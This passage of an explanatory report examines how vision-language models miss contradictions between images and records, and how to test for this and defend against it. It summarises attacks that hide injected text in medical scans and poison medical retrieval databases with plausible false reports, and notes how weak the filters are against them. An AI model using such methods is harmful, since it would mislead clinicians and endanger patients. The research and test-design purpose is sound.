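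A radiologist who opened such a scan would see the added report, so the researchers also tried text that human reviewers could not perceive. This hidden text raised the median false positive rate from about 41% to 84%. A defensive prompt brought the rate down to 67%, but three models still reported a tumour in every tumour-free scan. None of the ten models had been validated for clinical diagnosis, and their false positive rates were already high on clean scans. The results therefore apply more to general-purpose models than to approved medical software.

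*Coupled or Independent?* (2026) describes an earlier study by Clusmann and colleagues, in which text inside medical images misled models across six kinds of imaging. Using a second copy of the model as a supervisor did not solve the problem for three of the four models. A supervisor that receives the same image also receives the same false text, so it isn't an independent check.

### False reports in a medical database

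In May 2026, Yang and colleagues published a database attack that does not require the attacker to know the user's question. It targets systems that look up similar past cases by image and give the model the reports from those cases.

The attack exploits how alike medical images are. Chest X-rays all show the same anatomy, so their embeddings form tight groups. Yang and colleagues sorted a sample of images into 40 groups and, for each group, slightly changed the pixels of one image to move its embedding towards the group's centre. A new patient's X-ray probably belongs to one of these groups, so the altered image is a likely match. The false records made up less than 1% of the database.

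The model might reject a report with an obvious error, so the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite genuine reports in ways that still sounded plausible. The false versions changed the severity of a finding, replaced a disease with one that looks similar, or made follow-up seem more or less urgent. A report altered in these ways may not contradict its image.

With CLIP and one collection of chest X-rays, a false record was the top result for 33% of questions. At least one false record appeared in the top three for 61% of questions and in the top five for 76%. The effect on the answers was smaller, with performance falling by an average of 8.78% across all models and tasks when the systems retrieved only the top result.

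False records did more harm when the model needed records to answer well. On yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, GPT-5 scored 88% without records and 87% when the system retrieved a false one, on a scale where guessing scores 0. On slides of colorectal tissue, it scored 45% without records, about 92% with genuine ones, and 0 with a false one.

Seven filters did little to keep the false records out. At the top-five setting, the best filter, which compared each image with its text, cut the share of questions with a false record from 76% to 58%. The other six left it at 70% or more. Two doctoral students in medicine also struggled to find the false reports in a pool of 200, but they had only the texts.

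The study covers flat images such as X-rays and tissue slides, not three-dimensional scans. Apart from GPT-4o, the commercial models it tested were lighter 2025 versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker needs a representative sample of the database, which Yang and colleagues say an outsider could collect by querying the system. The attack lowers accuracy in general, so it would be a poor way to target a particular patient.

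### X-rays filed under the wrong patient

People also miss mismatches when they have little to compare. Two patients' chest X-rays can look alike, so a radiologist may not notice that a technician has filed one under the wrong name. *Increasing rate of detection of wrong-patient radiographs* (Tridandapani, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2013) tested a simple remedy, a photo of the patient taken at the same time as the X-ray.

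Ten radiologists each read 20 pairs of X-rays, a recent one and an older one for comparison. The researchers didn't tell them that two to four of the pairs mixed up two patients. The radiologists then read a second set with photos attached. The researchers did not explain the photos' purpose, and some readers deliberately ignored them, according to Medical Xpress (2013). *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* (Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues, 2019) also gives the detection rates from two later studies.

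| Readers | Mismatches noticed without photos | With photos |
|---|---|---|
| 10 radiologists, with no instructions about the photos | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| 5 radiologists, with instructions to include the photos | 0 of 20 (0%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| 90 radiologists, each reading either with or without photos | 9 of 29 (31%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |

In the first two studies, the same people read first without photos and then with them, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or growing suspicion. The third study rules this out because it randomly assigned each reader to one condition, and the rate still more than doubled. The photos did not noticeably slow reading in any study.

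Emory University Hospital in Atlanta later put cameras on its portable X-ray machines. The trigger for the X-ray also takes the photo, and software links the two by time and machine number. Staff noticed two wrong-patient errors in about the first 8,000 examinations. In one case, a trainee radiologist saw that the photo taken with a new X-ray showed a different woman from the photo taken with an X-ray six days earlier. The radiologist who read the earlier X-ray had missed the error because they had not looked at its photo. Three of the paper's seven authors also list an affiliation with a company, Camerad Technologies.

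Photos may prevent other mix-ups too. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* reports that emergency department staff placed fewer orders for the wrong patient when a photo appeared at the top of the patient's record. The study was not randomised, and the sickest patients were less likely to have photos.

### What a model would need

The photo works because it is evidence of identity that doesn't depend on the name someone entered. A model would need the same kind of evidence, preferably with a dedicated face matcher to compare the photos, as at the reception desk. A hospital could also do without a photo by comparing the X-rays themselves, as the software in *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors* does.

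The model would also need a reason to compare the photos and a way to report a mismatch. Radiologists did best when the researchers asked them to include the photos, although this compares separate small studies. MC-CXR's fixed list of 12 findings gave models no way to report that the earlier X-ray belonged to someone else, so a model that detected the mismatch would have scored the same as one that didn't.

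Adding a photo without checking that it and the X-ray come from the same patient could make matters worse. Trick-or-Treat told the models in its prompt that both images came from one patient, and they often described the photo in a way that fitted the X-ray. A hospital system that did the same with a misfiled X-ray would give the model a false premise. The photo is also less useful against an intruder, who may be able to replace it along with the X-ray.

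## How to test a model for missed contradictions

A test for missed contradictions has to allow a warning as an answer, which MC-CXR did not. It also needs cases without contradictions, because a model that warns about every case will catch every contradiction.

### Inventing a staff

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model would miss a contradiction at Ruth Adeyemi's reception desk. The tester invents 100 staff members, each with a stored picture, four camera photos and a short record giving a name, a job and visible details such as hair, glasses and lanyard colour. No model has learned about these people in training, so it can answer only from the photo and the record.

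The records are easy to write. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024) pairs each face with a made-up name, job, address, and medical and criminal history, which is a useful pattern, though records for a staff directory need much less detail.

An image generator can produce the faces, but *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) shows that six synthetic face datasets contain faces leaked from the real photos used to train the generators. A synthetic face may therefore closely resemble a real person who never agreed to take part. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) notes that developers of synthetic sets usually require each face to have a low similarity to all the others, which leaves out the siblings, parents and twins that real collections contain. If the tester links a photo to the wrong record in such a set, the two people will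 look obviously different.

Using volunteers avoids both problems, as long as some of them look alike. They have to consent to this particular use, including having their pictures sent to the company that runs the model.

### Six conditions

The tester asks the same question in every condition: "Who is the visitor, and what colour is their lanyard?" Adeyemi's lanyard is really blue.

| Condition | Photo | Record | Good answer |
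|---|---|---|---|
| Sources agree | Adeyemi, blue lanyard | Adeyemi's, blue lanyard | Adeyemi, blue, with no warning |
| Image changed | Adeyemi, red lanyard | Adeyemi's, blue lanyard | Reports the disagreement |
| Record changed | Adeyemi, blue lanyard | Adeyemi's, red lanyard | Reports the disagreement |
| Link changed | Adeyemi, blue lanyard | Hale's, with his picture and a blue lanyard | Reports that the faces differ |
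| Image alone | Adeyemi, blue lanyard | None | Blue, name unknown |
| Text alone | None | Adeyemi's, blue lanyard | Adeyemi, blue |

Testing both the image-changed and the record-changed conditions guards against a mistake that *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) describes. A model that gives the text's answer may be biased toward that answer whatever its source, rather than following the text. If a model tends to answer "red", it will seem to follow the record when only the record lists red, and to follow the photo when only the photo shows red.

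The two single-source conditions show whether the model can read each source. If it gets the lanyard colour right in only 85 of 100 photos shown alone, it may miss conflicts in the other 15 because it misread the photo. The tester should report the detection rate for all 100 cases and for those 85. For a changed link, the equivalent check is to show the camera photo and the stored picture without names and ask whether they show the same person. Some models refuse to compare faces, so the tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers. CMC-Bench also varies which source is right, but the single-source conditions add a direct check on reading.

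Editing a photo can leave traces that reveal which cases are conflicts. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025), a test with everyday photos, altered the captions rather than the images because image editing often produces unnatural results. If the test uses volunteers, the tester can hand Adeyemi a red lanyard and take another photo. If a change can only be made with editing software, the tester should also run the photos that match their records through the same software, so that both sets carry similar traces.

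A further control is a change that contradicts nothing, such as a different phone extension in the record. It helps separate the effect of a contradiction from the effect of any change. *SIGNPOST-Bench* altered the writing on signs and shopfronts in photos and asked 20 models where the photos were taken. Text pointing to the wrong place increased the average error by 1,577 km compared with the same photos with the writing removed. Unrelated text that pointed to no particular place increased it by 959 km, so much of the harm did not require a geographical contradiction.

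### What to vary

The wrong record can resemble the right one closely or hardly at all. Half of the changed links might point to a random colleague's record, and the other half to the record of someone of the same sex, age and hair colour. The second kind is more realistic, because a face matcher is likely to confuse people who look similar. A changed detail can also be close to the original, such as navy for blue, or far from it, such as red for blue.

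The way the record is presented also matters. It can appear before or after the photo, as typed text or a picture of a staff card, and in a block marked as database content or in the user's message. The order alone can change which source a model follows, so a result from one layout may not hold for another.

The tester should also try at least three levels of prompting:

- the plain question, with no mention of conflicts
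- the plain question, plus an instruction to say so if the photo and record disagree
- a direct question about whether the photo and record disagree

The plain question is closest to what a receptionist would ask. The direct question shows whether the model can find the contradiction when asked to look for it. Testing every combination of options would require thousands of runs, so it is simpler to fix a baseline and change one option at a time.

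### Counting the answers

Let C be the number of conflict cases. Each answer to a conflict case goes into one of four groups: the model reports a conflict (D), gives the text's answer without comment (T), gives the image's answer without comment (I), or does something else, such as refusing (O). Let A be the number of agreeing cases and F the number of those in which the model reports a conflict.

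text-following rate = T / C

image-following rate = I / C

conflict detection rate = D / C

false alarm rate = F / A

If the model says that the record and photo disagree and then picks one, the tester counts the answer as a detection and notes the choice separately. The tester should calculate the image-following rate from the first two conflict conditions only. The rate makes sense for lanyard colours but not for the names in changed links, because a photo does not show a name.

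Suppose that each staff member supplies four conflicts, one with a changed image, one with a changed record and two with changed links, as well as four agreeing cases. That makes 400 of each. Under the plain question, the model reports 60 of the conflicts, so its detection rate is 60/400, or 15%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.035

The rate is therefore 15%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. The model raises 8 false alarms in the 400 agreeing cases, or 2%. The simple formula is less reliable with so few false alarms. The Wilson interval, which works better for small counts, gives a range of about 1% to 4%.

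Both margins assume that the cases are independent, but the same 100 people appear four times each. If the model's success depended entirely on who was in the photo, the 400 conflicts would provide no more information than 100 conflicts with different people, and the margin would double to 7 points. Adding people therefore narrows the margin more than adding photos of each person. To compare two prompts on the same cases, the tester can use McNemar's test, as in Trick-or-Treat.

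### Why the false alarm rate matters

A model's detection rate depends on how well it distinguishes conflicts from agreement and how readily it gives a warning. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each.

We can treat the model as if it gives each case a score for how badly the sources disagree and warns whenever the score passes a threshold. We assume the scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 when the sources agree and one centred on d′ ("d-prime") when they conflict, both with a standard deviation of 1. The larger d′ is, the better the model can tell the two kinds of case apart.

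The model warns in 2% of agreeing cases. The top 2% of a bell curve lies more than 2.05 standard deviations above its centre, so the threshold is at 2.05. The model also warns in 15% of conflicts, and the top 15% of a curve begins 1.04 above its centre. The centre of the conflict curve must therefore be at 2.05 − 1.04, or about 1.0. In general:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate) = −1.04 − (−2.05) ≈ 1.0

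Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the model can't distinguish the two kinds of case. A model with a d′ of 1.0 that had to pick the conflict from a pair of cases, one conflicting and one agreeing, would be right about 76% of the time. If the cases are independent, the 95% range for d′ is about 0.7 to 1.3, and most of that uncertainty comes from having only eight false alarms.

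The same model could produce very different detection rates if a prompt made it more or less cautious:

| Conflicts detected | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.0 |

A company could advertise the 90% even if the model were no better at spotting contradictions. A model that warned at random in 15% of all cases would have a d′ of 0 and still match the 15% detection rate. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) makes a similar point about models that answer when they should abstain. Refusing everything brings that error rate close to zero, but the model then fails on valid inputs, so neither the error rate nor performance on valid inputs means much alone.

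Even the cautious version would be of little use at the desk. If the software linked 10 of 1,000 visitors to the wrong record, the model would catch one or two of those errors and raise about 20 false alarms.

### CLASH: one contradiction in a caption

CLASH shows how models divide among these groups when the answer choices allow for a conflict. Popordanoska and colleagues took photos and captions from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and had a language model change one object or one attribute in each caption. A photo of a man with a snowboard might get a caption about skis. People checked the 1,289 test cases. In each case, the model being tested chose among the image's answer, the text's answer, a plausible wrong answer, and "Conflicting information – cannot answer".

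| Model | Conflict | Image's answer | Text's answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 2.9% | 8.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 1.1% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 63.9% | 12.7% | 20.0% | 3.4% |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7% | 25.5% | 52.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.6% | 69.6% | 12.3% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.1% | 77.0% | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.1% | 32.3% | 44.7% | 23.0% |

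The prompts in the supplement to *CLASH* told models to choose the conflict option if the image and description contradicted each other, and every list of answers included that option, although Popordanoska and colleagues describe this as spontaneous detection. The scores of GPT-5 and Gemini show that strong models can find simple contradictions when told to look for them, but not how often the same models would report them without that instruction.

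InstructBLIP's 64% is the highest score from an open model, but the model also appears to raise many false alarms. When the researchers restored the original captions, it answered only 43% of the questions correctly. If all its errors there were false alarms, its d′ would be about 0.2, barely better than chance. The published results for consistent captions leave out GPT-5 and Gemini, the two leading models, so their d′ can't be calculated.

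Detection rates also varied with the answer format and the type of contradiction. When models wrote their own answers, GPT-4.1 mini's detection rate rose from 14% to 40%, and GPT-5's fell from 87% to 81%, mainly because it gave more empty answers. In the multiple-choice test, GPT-5 caught 95% of changed colours but 76% of changed numbers, and it caught 68% of spatial conflicts, such as left swapped for right, in a small extra set.

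The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 15,000 examples, half with altered captions and half with original ones, so that it wouldn't learn to warn every time. In the written-answer test, its detection rate rose from 0% to 76.9%, while its accuracy on questions with consistent captions fell slightly, from 92.8% to 91.2%. Its false alarm rate is therefore at most 8.8%, and its d′ is at least 2.1.

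The training and test examples came from the same process, so the model may have learned to spot only this particular kind of edit. Its score on OKVQA, a test of general questions about images, also fell from 61% to 44%, so anyone who uses a model trained this way should also test its performance on ordinary tasks.

### Wrong names and false facts

*Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Du and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents MMKC-Bench, a test that resembles corrupted records more closely. Some of its entries keep a picture but replace the name with another of the same type, so that the Sydney Opera House becomes the Eiffel Tower. Others keep the name but change a fact, such as Elon Musk's year of birth. The researchers gave models both true and altered entries and asked whether there was a conflict, yes or no. They published accuracy for both true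 and altered entries, so readers can calculate d′.

| Model | Wrong names detected | False alarms | d′ | False facts detected | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87% | 8% | 2.5 | 51% | 11% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 11% | 1.8 | 69% | 25% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 27% | 1.8 | 76% | 34% | 1.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 44% | 5% | 1.5 | 67% | 2% | 2.5 |

GPT-4o mini detected more wrong names than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also raised more than twice as many false alarms, and the two models have the same d′. On false facts, GPT-4o mini has the highest detection rate but the lowest d′. Ranking models by detection rate alone would put it first for both wrong names and false facts.

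How often the models accepted a false fact also depended on the type of fact. In a multiple-choice test that didn't ask about conflicts, the four models accepted false dates about people 64% to 96% of the time, but false occupations only 2% to 11% of the time. A staff test that altered only job titles might therefore miss a weakness with dates. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models could have learned the correct dates and occupations in training, unlike Adeyemi's job.

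### Finding a planted error on a page

*Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)* (Yan, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could locate an error among many other details. The researchers planted one inconsistency in each of 534 web pages, slides and posters, and asked models which elements were inconsistent. OpenAI's o1 found 51% of the errors and GPT-4o found 33%, while each of the four open models found less than 18%. Scores fell as pages became more crowded.

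MMIR tests how well a model finds an error after being told that one exists. Every page contains an error, so the test can't measure the false alarm rate. Some of the contradictions are between two pieces of text, so a model could find them without comparing text with an image.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that used MMIR pages, compared how often models reported a contradiction with and without being asked to look for one. The researchers first gave models ordinary tasks that relied on a contradictory detail, such as a brand name that differs between two parts of a product page. OpenAI's o3 reported the contradiction in 25% of cases and GPT-4o in 32%. When the researchers asked directly whether the page contained a contradiction, o3's rate rose to 75%, but GPT-4o's fell slightly, to 29%.

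The correct answer to that direct question was always yes, so some of o3's improvement could reflect a greater tendency to answer yes. Its 25% on ordinary tasks is a better guide to what users would see than its 75% on the direct question.

The researchers also asked models to write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning mentioned contradictions more often than the final answer did, by 35 percentage points for o3 and 38 for GPT-4o. In the staff test, the tester should score the reasoning and the answer separately, because a receptionist who sees only "Ruth Adeyemi, blue lanyard" won't see any doubt the model expressed in its reasoning.

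### Where harder questions lower the score

*CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 14,690 questions about online shopping, many of them with planted contradictions. The questions have three levels. Perception questions test a single skill, such as reading a brand name. Integration questions combine two or three skills, for example to decide whether two listings are for the same product. Reasoning questions require the model to combine several clues, for example to decide whether a seller is using another company's brand to promote an unrelated product.

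Tian and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls steadily from one level to the next. Averaging their published scores by level gives a different pattern:

| | Perception | Integration | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 85% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 79% | 73% |
| InternVL3-78B | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69% | 79% | 63% |
| Human experts | 93% | 95% | 88% |

Accuracy rises at the middle level and drops at the last. Guessing doesn't explain the drop, although the levels contain different tasks with different numbers of options. Models averaged 90% on a two-option question about whether a brand sells a certain kind of product, and 66% on a four-option question about what role a brand plays in a listing. Guessing alone would score 50% and 25%. After a correction for guessing, the scores are about 79% and 55%, so the gap is still about 24 points.

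The staff test can copy the useful part of this design by breaking a failure into steps. For a missed link, the tester can ask the model to describe the visitor, describe the stored picture, say whether the two match, and then say who the visitor is. If the model answers the first three correctly and still calls the visitor Hale, it has the information but isn't using it to identify the visitor.

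### The same record in another format

A model that follows a typed record more often than a photo may trust records more, or it may simply handle typed text better. REST, the test by van Sprang and colleagues, can serve as a control for this. They gave 15 models the same questions as typed text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two, and measured agreement:

agreement = questions with the same answer in all three formats / all questions

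The results cover only questions whose text the model had first transcribed perfectly, so misreading can't explain the differences. Agreement across formats still ranged from 6.6% for the smallest DeepSeek-VL2 model to 90.7% for GPT-5 mini. Of the questions that GPT-5 mini answered correctly in at least one format, it got 8.7% wrong in another. GPT-4o mini scored 84% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when the questions were typed and 77% when they were shown as pictures.

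In the staff test, the tester can show each record once as typed text and once as a picture of a staff card. The content is the same, so if "blue lanyard" influences the answer less on the card, the difference is due to format. The tester should also run this comparison on cases where the photo and record agree, and on the record alone, to see how many answers change when there is no conflict. REST can't supply an equivalent control for the visitor's photo, because its pictures contain only text and a written description of a face always leaves something out.

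### Traps

A model can score well by checking only sex and age if every wrong record belongs to someone who differs from the person in the image in one of those details. Reporting results separately for colleagues who resemble that person and colleagues who don't will show whether the model is relying on those two details.

A question can also point the model to the conflict without mentioning it. Every question in CLASH was about the altered detail, where the sources disagreed, such as the colour of a cat whose colour the researchers had changed. A receptionist is more likely to ask who the visitor is, so the staff test should include questions that aren't about the altered detail.

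The tester's labels may be wrong. If the tester labels a lanyard blue but it looks grey in the photo, a model is right to report no conflict with a record that lists it as grey. Human reviewers kept 534 of the 747 edited pages they examined for MMIR, and reviewers for CrossCheck-Bench marked 12% of the questions they checked as needing revision. Flawed examples can also harm training. When Popordanoska and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 30,000 unfiltered examples, its detection rate was 52%, compared with 77% when they used a filtered set half that size. Two people should label each staff photo without seeing the record, and the tester should drop the cases on which they disagree.

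Automatic graders make mistakes. CLASH's software counted a written answer as a detection if it contained a form of "conflict" or "contradict". That rule counts "There is no conflict" as a detection but misses "The caption mentions skis, but he is holding a snowboard". For most models, the results closely matched those of two language models acting as judges. For mPLUG-Owl-1, however, the detection rate was 6.6% according to the software and 2.4% and 2.7% according to the judges.

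Small grading errors matter most when the true number of false alarms is small. In the worked example, a grader that mistook 1% of ordinary answers for warnings would count about 12 false alarms instead of 8. People should therefore grade every apparent false alarm and a random sample of the other answers, without knowing which condition each answer came from.

### Faces and names

| Test | Material | Is the model told or asked about conflicts? | Results for consistent cases | Faces and names |
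|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASH | Everyday photos with captions | Told that they are possible | Some open models | None |
| CrossCheck-Bench | Product listings and videos | Depends on the task | Not separate | None |
| MMIR | Web pages, slides and posters | Told to find one | None | A category of 84 mislabelled objects, places, brands and people |
| MMKC-Bench | Pictures with names and facts | Asked directly | Yes | Well-known people, among other subjects |
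| REST | Pictures of text | No conflicts | Does not apply | None |

MMKC-Bench comes closest to testing whether a model notices a wrong name on a face, but its detection results combine people with buildings and other subjects. It also relies on the people being famous, because a model can't tell that a name is wrong for a face it doesn't know.

The changed-link condition is the fairer test for unknown people, because the model can compare the visitor with Hale's stored picture. None of these five tests includes that condition.

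## How contradictions can be caught or resolved

A system can keep a false record from affecting an answer by rejecting it before the model sees it. A good way to check a record is to compare its picture and text with verified reference data. Comparing the picture's embedding with the caption's is not enough, because true and false captions get similar scores. Researchers first built reference-based checks for social media, where people spread rumours by putting false captions on real photos, a practice they call image repurposing.

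### MEIR: names swapped at random

*Deep Multimodal Image-Repurposing Detection* (Sabir, AbdAlmageed and colleagues, 2018) introduced MEIR, a dataset of Flickr photos with descriptions and GPS coordinates. The fakes in an earlier dataset had whole captions swapped at random, so a photo of a cat might get a caption about a car. Sabir and colleagues made subtler fakes. They used software to find the people, places and organisations in a description and replace one with a name of the same type from an unrelated photo, so a Lego model "by Dilip" became one "by Neil Gaiman". When they replaced a place, they also changed the GPS coordinates to match.

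The dataset contained 28,976 fakes, half with a false place and about a quarter each with a false person or organisation. The reference set held 82,156 genuine entries. To check an entry, the detector retrieved the most similar reference entry and compared the two. It reached an AUC of 0.88, or 0.81 without GPS coordinates, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The reference set was built to include a genuine entry related to each fake, but a real office can't rely on having one. Random name swaps also make unconvincing fakes, since they might put a man's name on Ruth Adeyemi's photo.

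### AIRD: a counterfeiter against a detector

In *AIRD*, Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a detector against a second program, the counterfeiter, which picks deceptive names. Given a face and its true name, the counterfeiter finds the three most similar faces of other people in the reference data, scores them, and uses the name of the best-scoring one.

Strictly, it blends the three names, because training can gradually adjust the weights of a blend but not an all-or-nothing choice. Lowering a setting called the temperature brings the blend closer to a single name. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, but 98%, 2% and almost zero at 0.25.

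The detector receives a face and a claimed name, and searches the reference data once by image and once by name. Suppose someone presents Tom Hale's photo as Adeyemi's. The image search returns the three most similar faces, which are Hale's, so the name on them doesn't match the claimed name. The name search returns three pictures of Adeyemi, whose face doesn't match the photo. The software at the reception desk searches only by image, so it has nothing to check the result against.

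The two programs train on the same quantity, which the detector tries to raise and the counterfeiter tries to lower:

max over D, min over C: E[log D(i, m)] + E[log(1 − D(i, C(i, m)))]

Here i is the image, m is its true name, and C(i, m) is the counterfeiter's false name. D is the detector's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a pair is genuine, and E is the average over the training examples. Suppose the detector gives Adeyemi's true pair 0.9 and a false one 0.2. The sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or −0.33, compared with 0 for a perfect detector. If the counterfeiter finds a closer look-alike and the detector gives that pair 0.7, the sum falls to log 0.9 + log 0.3, or −1.31. The detector then has to learn finer differences to raise the sum again.

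The full objective adds two more kinds of fake, one with a random name (m_r) and one with the name of the most similar other person (m_c):

E[log(1 − D(i, m_r))] + E[log(1 − D(i, m_c))]

For faces, Jaiswal and colleagues used 16,377 photos of 1,649 people. They kept 20% for testing and used the rest for both training and reference. The test mixed correctly named photos with photos given a random name or a look-alike's name.

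| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MEIR's detector | 65% | 0.76 |
| Compare the face with pictures stored under the claimed name | 86% | 0.93 |
| Compare the claimed name with the names of the nearest faces | 89% | 0.90 |
| AIRD's detector, trained without the counterfeiter | 90% | 0.95 |
| AIRD | 93% | 0.97 |

The counterfeiter added 3 percentage points of accuracy. On landmarks AIRD scored 94%, but on matching paintings to their artists it scored only 77%.

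The face result is less impressive than it looks. The published scores are consistent with a test that had two fakes for every genuine pair, in which case a detector that called everything fake would score 67%. The scores also suggest that AIRD wrongly flagged about 15% of genuine pairs, plus or minus 10 percentage points because of rounding. Since the reference data came from the same people as the test photos, the study doesn't show how AIRD performs on people who aren't in the reference data.

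Face matchers have improved so much that AIRD's results are now mainly of historical interest, but the search by name is still useful. An office could fetch a trusted picture of the person named in the record and have a modern matcher compare it with the camera's photo. That would expose the attack in which someone stores Hale's picture in Adeyemi's record, as long as the attacker can't reach the trusted picture.

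### News photos and coordinated edits

Later work turned to news photos that illustrate the wrong story, which researchers call out-of-context images. The main test, NewsCLIPpings, replaces the photo in a news item with a similar one from a different event. *D-SECURE* (2026) describes this dataset and COSMOS, a detector that learns which captions usually accompany an image. Both treat the image and caption as a whole. A later dataset, DGM4, also records which words and image regions were altered. *Fact or Fake?* (2026) describes a further shift, from scoring how well an image and text fit together to checking them against evidence from the web.

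Outside evidence matters because a photo may not show the fact in dispute. *SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of an aerial photo of a 2018 flood in Japan, captioned as a 2025 flood in "City A". The caption fits the photo, and a news report of flooding in City A would seem to support it. Only a source that identifies the photo itself can show that the caption is false. Ni's detector was 84.6% accurate with web evidence and 64.3% without it. On NewsCLIPpings, where half the pairs are genuine, it scored 91.5%.

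A careful forger can also make the image and text agree. To test this, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SAMM, a dataset of 260,970 news items, in *Beyond Artificial Misalignment*. In about 80,000 items, they swapped one celebrity's face for another's and changed the name in the text to match. In about 69,000 more, they changed a person's expression and the words describing their mood. The remaining 111,000 were genuine.

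One detector looks up each name in a reference file of celebrities' pictures, occupations and achievements. A story in which a footballer wins the Nobel Prize in Literature would conflict with the file even if the photo and caption agreed. The detector scored 94.7% with the file and 91.0% without it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, without special training, scored 55%, slightly less than it would get by calling everything fake if 57% of the test set were fake.

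The file therefore explains only a small part of the detector's success. The detector probably also learned to recognise traces of the editing software, since the training and test fakes were made with the same few programs. A newer program might leave different traces.

At the reception desk, the equivalent attack would replace both the picture and the name in Adeyemi's record with Hale's. The new record would be consistent, so only an outside source, such as the payroll list, would show that Adeyemi's record had disappeared.

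### When the reference data is false too

An attacker may also be able to add false entries to the reference data. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that forgers can use the same sources as fact-checkers. Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection*, measured the damage from false web evidence. They had GPT-4 write texts supporting and texts disputing each caption, and an image generator make variations on real pictures. When they mixed these with genuine search results in roughly equal amounts, the accuracy of leading out-of-context detectors fell by more than 9 percentage points.

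Ni's tests show a similar weakness. Planted false evidence reduced the accuracy of a standard detector from 80.5% to 69.8% and the accuracy of Ni's own detector from 84.6% to 78.2%. Ni had trained that detector on damaged evidence, which is probably part of the reason its accuracy fell less.

Yan and colleagues propose two defences and report that both help. One uses CLIP to rank text evidence by its similarity to the photo and picture evidence by its similarity to the caption. The other checks the photo against the text most similar to the caption. Both rely on similarity, which is a poor guide to truth. In Yan and colleagues' data, the generated evidence was about as similar to the claims as the genuine evidence. An attacker who writes false text to score well, as Edemacu and Shokri did, might even benefit from the ranking.

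Reference data is safer when few people can change it. A folder of verified staff photos that only a company's personnel office can edit is safer than photos from the web, where anyone can post.

### Training models on conflicts

When a contradictory pair gets past these checks, the model has to notice the conflict itself, and asking it to look for one often isn't enough. A small extension of *SIGNPOST-Bench* tested this by asking two models whether the writing in altered street photos was consistent with the scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 35% of the conflicts and GPT-4o mini flagged 14%. In *Mixed Signals*, using separate prompts for the image and text gave mixed results.

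Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, compared prompting with two kinds of training. Their dataset, MMMC, has 20,000 questions that assume something false about a photo:

- In an object conflict, the question mentions something that isn't there, such as the colour of a ball in a photo without one.
- In an attribute conflict, the object is there but has a different property, such as a green apple that the question calls red.
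- In a relationship conflict, the objects are there but in a different arrangement, such as a cat that is on the floor instead of the table.

With the prompting method, the model was told to check that the image contained what the question mentioned. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 10,000 good answers, such as "The image does not contain a ball." In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers to 1,000 questions and received +1 for each answer that another model judged to mean the same as the reference answer, and −1 otherwise. The table shows how often each model then accepted the false assumption.

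| Model | No remedy | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 57% | – | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48% | 37% | 32% | 20% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 41% | 60% | 33% | 17% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67% | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84% | 85% | 52% | 30% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 71% | 70% | 70% | 57% |

Reinforcement learning worked best but was less stable. The standard deviation of Qwen2-VL-7B's error rate between runs was 5 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for fine-tuning. InstructBLIP at one point began producing long, repetitive answers. It also lost about half its score on one general test after fine-tuning and about three quarters on two others after reinforcement learning. Qwen2-VL-7B lost almost nothing on most general tests, so the loss depends heavily on the model.

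Relationship conflicts were the hardest. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2-VL-7B still accepted the false assumption in 40% of them, compared with 26% of attribute conflicts and 14% of object conflicts.

Every MMMC question contains a false assumption, so the results don't include a false alarm rate. Qwen2-VL-7B's stable results on general tests suggest that it didn't learn to deny every assumption. The conflicts are also between a photo and a question, and models may treat a database record differently than a question.

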